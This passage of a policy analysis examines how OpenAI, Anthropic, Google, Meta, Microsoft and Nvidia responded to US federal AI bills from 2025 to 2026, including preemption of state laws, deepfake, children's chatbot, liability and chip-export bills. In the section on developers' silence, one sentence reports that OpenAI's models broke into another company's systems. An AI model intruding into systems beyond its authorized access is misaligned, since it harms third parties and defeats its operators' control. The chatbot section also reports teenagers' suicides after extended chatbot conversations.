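The simplest explanation for developers' silence on S. 2938 is that the bill was unlikely to pass. It went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had said at the May 2025 hearing that the United States could not let even "supposedly benign" regulation choke innovation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action after the referral. Endorsing the bill would have annoyed Cruz without achieving anything, and opposing it would have drawn attention to a bill that was already stalled.

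In the same month, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules. *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta, TechNet and NetChoice all praised it. Their praise makes inattention an unlikely reason for the companies' silence on S. 2938, but it is weak evidence for or against the other explanations. Cruz's bill had better prospects because he chaired the committee, and praising a chairman's bill carries little reputational risk.

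Trade associations attack bills by name, even ones from Hawley and Blumenthal. NetChoice said their earlier No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act showed that lawmakers were keener to regulate AI than to understand it. If developers had badly wanted to stop S. 2938 without opposing it publicly, an association would have been the obvious way to do it. The lack of any statement against the bill from NetChoice, TechNet or CCIA suggests that developers were not very worried about it, though BSA or ITI may have said something.

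Embarrassment is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's silence on H.R. 9917. The company could hardly have opposed an off switch in the week it admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems. But not replying to one reporter by a deadline is very weak evidence, and OpenAI may just have been busy.

Direct evidence of private talks between sponsors and developers exists only for H.R. 8094. Beyer told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*) that the bill's sponsors had held "lots of conversations" with the companies behind foundation models. The bill lets developers comply through their existing model cards, a term the companies might have requested, though there is no evidence that they did. The same article reported that the industry wanted one federal transparency rule instead of several state ones. H.R. 8094 has no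 preemption clause, so companies may be withholding support until it has one.

Developers could also negotiate with the White House. According to Lau and colleagues, The Information reported in late July that the White House had shared its draft standards for voluntary reviews with the leading AI companies, which were sending back comments. A company that hoped to shape a voluntary system had little reason to endorse S. 5061, which would make part of it compulsory, and might not have wanted to attack the bill either.

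A committee markup would be the best test of why the companies have kept quiet. If they published their views soon after one was scheduled, they had probably been quiet because the bill seemed unlikely to advance. If they stayed silent while their associations objected, embarrassment would be a more likely explanation. If they had been negotiating privately, the bill's text should change, for example by gaining a new preemption clause or a clearer exemption for testing, and companies that had never mentioned the bill should then endorse it.

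Lobbying reports can provide evidence sooner. The reports for July through September 2026, due on October 20, cover the first weeks of both S. 5061 and H.R. 9917. If a company lists either bill, that shows it has not dismissed the bill, but not whether it supports or opposes it. A senator could find that out by asking the company's chief executive under oath about the numbered bill and insisting on a yes or no, much as Graham did with Altman in 2023.

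## Attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 to early 2026

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for advice on a national AI plan. Several developers criticized state laws in their replies. Some of these developers later said nothing about mandatory federal testing.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In its March 13 submission, OpenAI (2025) proposed relief from state rules for developers that worked with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and shared what they knew about risks and capabilities. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but the preemption it requested covered only rules on the security of frontier models. It gave California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example.

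OpenAI wanted a federal law that would restrain the states and keep developers' cooperation voluntary. It conceded in a footnote to its submission that preemption requires an act of Congress, so Meyer (2025) was slightly wrong to conclude, in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, that OpenAI did not want federal legislation.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models and for a "unified national framework" focused on national security. For AI applications, Google wanted regulators to build on existing rules for each sector and add new ones only where clearly necessary. Google did not say what the framework should require of frontier developers, or that Congress should have one in place before preempting state laws.

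In published summaries, the other three developers asked for less. Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. That article lists no request for preemption from Microsoft or Anthropic, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) lists none in its summary of Microsoft's filing. Short summaries can leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that the two companies did not ask for preemption.

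TechNet went further than any of them, asking for a moratorium on state legislation about frontier model development "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios. The moratorium had no end date, so it would have become permanent if Congress never agreed on standards.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 11, three days after Altman and Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, House Republicans released their own proposed moratorium. The final House wording, quoted by DLA Piper, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), the exceptions included generally applicable laws and measures that promote innovation. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state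 level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that the sponsors added an exception for laws with criminal penalties before the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

The House text was much broader than the preemption that OpenAI, Google and TechNet had requested in March, which concerned frontier models. The moratorium would also have covered ordinary software that makes decisions about people. States had by then passed dozens of laws on matters such as deepfakes, artists' rights and algorithmic discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. The moratorium's breadth gave many more people a reason to fight the bill.

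Republicans put the moratorium in their budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill cannot include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, therefore turned the ban into a condition on grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend high-speed internet.

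The new version would have added $500 million to the program, and any state that took a share would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Supporters called this voluntary, since a state could turn the new money down. *The AI Moratorium*, by legal researchers Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025), explained that another clause would have let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that broke the condition, and that this clause was not limited to the new money. A state that accepted a few million dollars and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could have lost its whole share of the $42.45 billion already committed.

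States that refused the new money would have been safer, but not entirely safe. If the Commerce Department took back an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the condition would apply when it awarded the money again. Bullock and Arnold also thought that private parties could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws, in which case a developer would not have had to wait for the department to act.

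Cruz disputed that existing money was at risk. But Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* pointed out that a condition covering only the new $500 million would have been simple to write.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions obey the chamber's rules, let the condition stay, but it didn't have enough votes. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about its effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some of those laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove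 the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

The margin makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Cruz was one of the 99, even though he had spent weeks trying to save it. By the time of the vote, the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and senators who liked the idea had nothing to gain by defending it.

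### Who supported the moratorium, and who said so

Anthropic publicly opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On June 5, 2025, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was too blunt and asked the White House and Congress for a federal transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). He objected partly to its length, because he thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as Fortune quoted him. He also objected that there was no clear plan for a federal response, and that a moratorium without one would be "the worst of both worlds", as reprinted in LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Neither objection rules out preempting state laws as part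 of a federal law that regulates developers.

Support from the other developers is harder to document. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, made the most explicit public case. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, called the moratorium "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* cites a June 18 Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that lobbyists for the big technology companies were urging the Senate to pass it. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* noted that none of those four companies would comment. After the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for major companies including Microsoft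 and Meta.

Bellan (2025), in *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill*, listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the Silicon Valley executives who favored the moratorium. This is a reporter's summary of a group's views, not a statement from OpenAI.

| Company | Public statements | News reports about the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked in March for preemption of state rules on frontier model security | Altman favored it |
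| Anthropic | Amodei opposed the moratorium on June 5 | Consistent with his public statement |
| Google | Asked in March for preemption of state laws on frontier models | Lobbied for it; declined to comment |
| Meta | Complained to OSTP about the cost of state rules | Lobbied for it as a top priority; declined to comment |
| Microsoft | Published summaries of its March submission list no request for preemption | Lobbied for it as a top priority; declined to comment |

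The reports about Meta are easy to believe because they fit its public complaints. Nothing in Microsoft's public statements suggests that it supported the moratorium, so the evidence that it did comes from journalists' accounts and its membership of an association that lobbied for the measure. The journalists are probably right, but Microsoft never had to explain publicly why it wanted states to stop enforcing AI laws for ten years.

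### The SANDBOX Act and the defense bill

By late August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Cruz's next bill, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), dealt with federal rules instead. Under a program run by OSTP, a company could apply for an exemption from a federal rule that stood in the way of its AI product. If approved, the company could test the product or offer it temporarily for two years, but it would still have to obey state law.

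Lau and colleagues reported that a Meta spokesperson commended Cruz and praised the proposal's "broad scope", saying it could benefit many kinds of businesses and "not just a select few". The research group Data & Society called the bill a "liability shield" for the industry. Also in September, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced H.R. 5388, which would revive the moratorium for five years.

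In November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted on a legal foundation's blog (WLF, 2026). He asked Congress to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so it is an attractive vehicle for proposals that cannot pass alone. Republicans were divided, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Cruz supported a single national standard, while Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the moratorium a gift to big technology companies. The defense bill became law in December without the moratorium.

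Lau and colleagues quote no AI developer on this attempt. Given the lobbying reported in August, OpenAI, Meta and Google probably wanted some federal action against state laws, but that lobbying does not show that any of them wanted a moratorium alone in the defense bill.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to act against state AI laws without Congress. It directed the Justice and Commerce Departments, along with the communications and consumer protection regulators, to identify and challenge "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department would also develop a policy restricting some broadband money for states with such laws, and other agencies would consider withholding grants. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December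 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, or find a grant whose terms let it withhold money. A draft of the order had relied on the Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to regulate interstate trade. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warned that the administration's legal theories could face significant obstacles in court. OpenAI had conceded the basic difficulty in its March footnote.

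The December roundup quotes politicians and advocacy groups on the order, but none of the five developers. A company could benefit from the order without endorsing it, since the Justice Department would bring the lawsuits and take the criticism.

### The White House framework and the Blackburn draft

Section 8 of the order directed Sacks and the OSTP director, Michael Kratsios, to draft recommendations for a preemptive federal law, as Littler explains. The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

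The framework would override state rules on transparency, algorithmic discrimination and the accountability of high-risk systems. States would keep their generally applicable laws, child protection laws, zoning powers and rules for their own use of AI. The framework proposed some federal rules, including age checks and limits on unauthorized digital replicas of people, but left oversight of AI to existing agencies and industry standards. In March 2026, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to the White House asking it to stop trying to block state AI laws (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

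Two days before the framework came out, Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which attached very different conditions to preemption. The bill would impose a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would require outside audits of high-risk systems for discrimination based on political affiliation. It would also end Section 230, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and declare that training AI on copyrighted works is not fair use. The White House wanted to leave the copyright question to the courts.

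The technology industry praised the White House framework for preempting state laws on developer liability and avoiding a new agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues quote none of the five developers on either proposal, but Blackburn's copyright clause contradicts the 2025 requests by OpenAI, Google and Meta for legal protection when training on publicly available material. Ending Section 230 would also expose Google and Meta to lawsuits over YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Neither company seems likely to accept the draft as written, even to secure preemption.

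### Should Congress override the states first?

Compliance costs are the main argument for preemption. In October 2025, NetChoice (2025) told OSTP that 50 different sets of rules would create "impossible compliance burdens". R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argues that such a patchwork raises barriers to entry and leaves established companies with fewer challengers. OpenAI's count of 781 bills overstates the problem, because most bills never pass and many have nothing to do with training a frontier model. Still, conflicting requirements in a few large states would cause real trouble. A better reply to the compliance argument is that these costs are a reason for Congress to write one rule, but don't justify removing state rules before it does.

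The R Street letter argues that temporary preemption would give Congress time to write a good law while existing laws and agencies kept working. A person defrauded with the help of AI could still rely on ordinary fraud law. But such laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they do not make a developer publish a safety plan or report a near miss. The Federation of American Scientists worried about this gap, warning of a "dangerous vacuum" if Congress blocked the states and then did nothing.

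A moratorium might also make a federal law less likely, because companies that already have relief from state laws lose one of their main reasons to accept federal duties. A moratorium of a year or two might avoid this problem, since companies would want a permanent federal law before the states regained their powers. But few members of Congress would feel much pressure from a deadline ten years away, and TechNet's proposal had no deadline at all.

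Later events support the opponents on this point. After the bare moratorium failed, members of Congress began pairing preemption with binding duties on developers, as in the June 2026 discussion draft. If the moratorium had passed, they might have proposed those duties anyway, but the companies would have had much less reason to accept them.

Another argument is that AI services cross state lines. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in a story republished by MarketBeat. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so California can in effect set the rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. This is a good argument for federal authority over frontier models, but it does not require a moratorium, since Congress can override California's rule by passing a better one.

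OpenAI's argument about China is weaker. The company told OSTP that state laws put American developers at a disadvantage because they are easier to enforce against American developers than against Chinese ones. But many federal rules would have the same effect, so the argument would also count against most regulation of American developers, including the mandatory federal rules that OpenAI requested in September 2026.

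### Preemption alone, or in exchange for federal duties

Of the five companies, only Anthropic clearly made federal duties for developers a condition of blocking state AI laws. Amodei wanted a national transparency standard for developers and opposed blocking state laws without one.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal amounted in practice to preemption without federal duties, because developers' cooperation was voluntary. Only companies that cooperated would receive protection from state laws and other benefits, such as classified threat intelligence and easier access to government contracts.

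Google's position is harder to classify. It asked for a national framework as well as preemption, and it accepted that some AI applications might need regulation. But it specified no duties for frontier developers and did not make preemption conditional on any, so its request was compatible with a ban on state laws covering frontier models that put no federal requirements in their place. Meta and Microsoft appear to have wanted the moratorium as it stood, if the reports of their lobbying are correct.

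These positions date from a time when a moratorium without federal regulation still seemed possible. The 99-to-1 vote and the failed defense bill attempt made that much less likely. WLF concluded in June 2026 that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, which means giving Democrats some of the regulation they want. A developer that accepted federal duties after these defeats may have become convinced that they were necessary, or may have accepted them in exchange for preemption. Anthropic asked for them before the Senate vote, when there was still a chance of getting preemption without them.

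## Bills on deepfakes, children's chatbots, liability and chip exports

Several narrower AI bills mostly burden people and companies other than the five developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who post sexual images of others without consent, and the chip export bills would reduce sales for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced models. Bills on children's chatbots and on liability would fall on the developers themselves. If companies tend to endorse bills that burden someone else, the developers should have supported the deepfake and chip export bills much more than the chatbot and liability bills.

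### Deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets penalties of up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, for AI forgeries as well as real photographs. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A developer whose model produced the image has no duty under the act unless it also runs a platform where people post it.

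Meta and Google run such platforms, and both publicly supported the bill. Complying costs them less than it costs a small website, because both already had ways for people to report intimate images. The act also shields a platform from lawsuits over anything it removes in good faith, so a cautious platform can take down whatever people complain about without checking, and users can lose lawful posts as a result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this objection before the bill passed. Microsoft asked Congress in July 2024 for a law against deepfake fraud, but that was a general call for legislation on a different problem.

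There is no sign that Meta or Google withdrew its support before President Trump signed the bill on May 19, 2025. The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, but it died when the House did not act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it again in February, and the House approved the Senate's text unchanged in April by 409 to 2. Congress never added a duty for AI developers or shortened the 48-hour removal deadline, so the companies had little reason to withdraw and never had to decide whether they would accept a stricter version.

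In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of real people. At the peak, they made more than 6,700 an hour, according to analyses cited in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Platforms' duty to remove such images did not begin until that May. The Senate responded by passing the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent. The bill would allow lawsuits against individuals who knowingly make or distribute the images, so a developer whose model made them would probably still owe no damages.

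The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, sexual or not, and make those who publish unauthorized replicas liable. Platforms would have to take replicas down after a complaint. Steptoe's summary of the 2026 version lists penalties for false complaints and exemptions for uses such as education and news. That version would also preempt state laws on digital replicas, except for rights to sue that existed on January 2, 2025.

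OpenAI endorsed the bill in the sponsors' July 2024 press release, and Google's YouTube endorsed it when the sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025. The bill would place little new burden on either company. Under the 2025 text, the maker of an AI tool is liable only if it designed the tool primarily to produce unauthorized replicas of particular people, which would rarely describe a general-purpose product like ChatGPT. YouTube would have to handle complaints, but it already scanned uploads for copyrighted music and film and was developing a similar system for faces and voices. A smaller video site would have to build such a system from scratch.

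Both endorsements were for texts older than the 2026 version. In August 2026 Steptoe listed the 2025 and 2026 bills as introduced.

### Children's chatbots and liability

On September 16, 2025, parents of children who were harmed after using chatbots testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented personalities. Both families had already sued.

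Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had introduced the CHAT Act shortly before the hearing. Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October. In July 2026, Husted and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the more detailed CHAT Act 2.0.

| Bill | Main duties | Who would pay |
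|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act (S. 2714, H.R. 7218) | Verify users' ages; protect minors who use chatbots | Chatbot companies, and users who have to prove their age |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062, H.R. 8623) | Verify users' ages; make disclosures to users | Chatbot companies, and users who have to prove their age |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) | Stop companion chatbots from encouraging physical harm, simulating romance with minors or posing as therapists; no targeted ads to minors | Companies that offer companion chatbots |
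| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Answer in court for harm that AI systems cause | Developers, and businesses that deploy their systems |

As introduced, the GUARD Act would also have banned companion chatbots for minors. It set fines of up to $100,000 for offering chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or encourage suicide. A company cannot keep children out without checking adults' ages too, so the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act would both affect nearly everyone who uses the chatbots they cover.

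On the day of the hearing, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would build a system to estimate users' ages and treat anyone whose age was uncertain as a minor, but he did not endorse a bill. One day after the GUARD Act was introduced, Character.AI said it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Lau and colleagues reported that in January 2026 OpenAI launched its age prediction and Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls. These changes would make the bills easier to comply with. They could also weaken the case for passing them, since a company can say it has already dealt with the problem.

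The companies were more willing to discuss state legislation. OpenAI agreed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on a joint ballot measure in California. The operating system would send apps a signal showing whether a user was a child, so companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to do part of the work. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. This is evidence of what Google would want from a federal bill, but it is not a position on one.

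There is little evidence of developers' positions on the federal bills. Lau and colleagues recorded the House CHAT bill and CHAT Act 2.0 in their roundups but quoted no developer on either. Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose corporate partners include Google, criticized the GUARD Act when it came out and argued for transparency and limits on manipulative design instead of a ban. In this coverage, none of the five developers endorses the CHAT, GUARD or AI LEAD Acts, though they may have commented elsewhere.

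Some objections to these bills are unrelated to companies' costs. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age checks and blanket bans did not work for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help fund, published the paper. It recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Its argument is reasonable against the GUARD Act as introduced but weaker against CHAT Act 2.0, many of whose rules concern what a companion chatbot may say or do to a minor.

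The AI LEAD Act could cost developers far more than any of the age-check bills. It would create a federal right to sue developers and deployers for harm to consumers or businesses, and foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive court papers. Jury awards are harder to budget for than age verification. Developers already face some of this risk under existing law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's suit go ahead and treated the Character.AI app as a product. The bill would spare future plaintiffs from having to win that point in each court. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and Altman over claims about ChatGPT's safety. The rival RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would instead give some developers immunity if they met certain conditions.

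A deal in July 2026 suggests that companies find child-safety legislation easiest to accept when the burden falls on criminals. According to Lau and colleagues, the White House arranged for Meta and Google to send lower-level executives, instead of their chief executives, to a Senate Judiciary hearing on children's safety online. In return, the administration backed the James T. Woods Act, which deals with sentences for sextortion. The parents of the boy it is named after condemned the deal and said the act was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip".

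In August 2026 Steptoe listed the CHAT, GUARD and AI LEAD Acts as introduced, but other bills had moved further. The House's KIDS Act includes a chatbot section that mainly requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, not a licensed professional. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee approved four proposals on children's online safety on August 5, some of them covering chatbots, and that several senators considered the House package "toothless". The committee unanimously approved one of the four, Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House and Senate would still have to agree on one text before January 3.

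### Chip exports

Companies need a license from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. The chip bills would make those licenses harder to get, or make sellers track chips after export. Sellers such as Nvidia and AMD would lose business. American buyers would have less competition for scarce chips, and American AI developers would face weaker Chinese rivals.

The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Representative John Moolenaar (R-Michigan), would require any seller seeking a license to export advanced chips to a country of concern, such as China, to certify that US customers had priority.

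The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense bill in 2025. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly supported it and that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they also supported it.

| Company | Position on the GAIN AI Act in 2025 | What it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed it publicly and lobbied against it | Sales to China |
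| Microsoft | Supported it publicly | Earlier access to chips for its data centers |
| Amazon | Reportedly supported it in private | Earlier access to chips, though it also designs its own |
| Anthropic | Supported it | More computing power from its cloud suppliers, and less for Chinese rivals |

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. If so, it could easily have signed the certificate, and the bill would have added little more than paperwork and delay. Its effort to defeat the bill suggests that it expected to lose more than that. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and, separately, Republican senators on December 3, 2025. Huang told reporters that he wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first", but criticized the bill that would have made this a legal requirement,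 according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Congress left the measure out of the final defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of lobbying to kill it.

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. A buyer in a third country can purchase chips legally and pass them on to China, and the seller may never find out. The bill would require a way to check where exported chips are, such as data center inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions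 that they were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relayed his account, which no written evidence supports and to which Nvidia did not respond. If Foster is right, the association was publicly objecting to something its best-known member could do, though that would not mean Nvidia wanted the bill to pass.

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875), a House bill written by Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, would limit the Commerce Department's discretion and require a license to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. The version negotiated for the 2026 defense bill would go much further, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least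 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips through data centers in other countries, which matters because a Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own.

Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were still lobbying in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions. In July, supporters had begun moving three of these provisions into the defense bill: AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The GAIN AI Act was not among them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers Beijing's response.

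Then in November, Huang stepped down after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving toward a consensus on limiting chip exports. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates said the news made legislation more likely.

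Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after the resignation. On December 3, 2026, exactly a year after criticizing the GAIN AI Act, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and promoted Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own software for detecting smuggling. Huang named no bill. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" But Huang had supported the same principle a year earlier while opposing the bill, so his testimony did not endorse the GAIN AI Act or the three bills then before Congress. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

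The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, backed the three bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate for AI safety legislation put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion passing at up to 65%. The advocate did not mention Scott's approval and may have spoken before it was reported.

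### Does cost explain the endorsements?

The chip bills fit the pattern best. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all reportedly supported a bill that would have helped them buy chips, and Nvidia, which would have lost sales, opposed it. Amazon's preference for keeping its support private also makes sense, since Nvidia is a major supplier and Amazon had little to gain from opposing it publicly.

But Anthropic's position may reflect its views on national security more than its access to chips. Dario Amodei has argued for years that China should not get the most advanced chips. He still supported restricting China's access in July 2026, weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two of Anthropic's own models off the market. That experience might have made a company concerned only with its own business more wary of export controls. However, chip controls still hurt Anthropic's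 Chinese competitors, so self-interest could explain the position just as well.

TAKE IT DOWN is the clearest exception, since Meta and Google supported it even though they had to pay to comply. The cost was small for companies of their size, and opposing a bill against sexual deepfakes of real people, many of them teenagers, would have looked terrible. Protecting children from chatbots is also popular, but the CHAT and GUARD Acts attracted no comparable support. This is probably because TAKE IT DOWN mostly required companies to speed up something they already did, while the GUARD Act would have taken a product away from some of their users.

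Nvidia's behavior in late 2026 is useful evidence of how companies respond to a scandal, although Nvidia is a chip supplier and the scandal was about espionage, not an AI disaster. Huang conceded the problem, repeated a principle that senators liked and offered Nvidia's own software as part of the solution. Nvidia also announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use that software. By then Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so accepting limits on sales there would have cost it less than in 2025, but Huang's written testimony still did not ask Congress to pass any legislation.

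The clause on foreign data centers could be a better test of the chip buyers' positions than the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power around the world, and this clause, unlike the earlier bill, could drive away some of their customers. Their support for the earlier bill is therefore weak evidence that they would support this one.

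## The FRONTIER Act

The deepfake and chip bills would place little burden on the five developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would place more on them by requiring outside audits and incident reports. It would also give them relief from some state AI laws, which OpenAI and Google had requested in 2025. Companies and advocacy groups have reacted to three versions of the bill. The sponsors changed its treatment of state laws each time, so a group's statement about one version is a poor guide to its view of the next.

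### Three versions in six months

Lori Trahan was an unlikely sponsor for a bill that overrides state laws. In a May 21, 2026 letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups reminded her that she had been "a strong supporter" of their campaign against preemption. They urged her to reject any deal with Jay Obernolte, whom they called the House's lead proponent of preemption.

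Two weeks later she and Obernolte released the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Much of it did not concern frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy and international standards among its subjects. DLA Piper found that the draft included text from several existing bipartisan bills.

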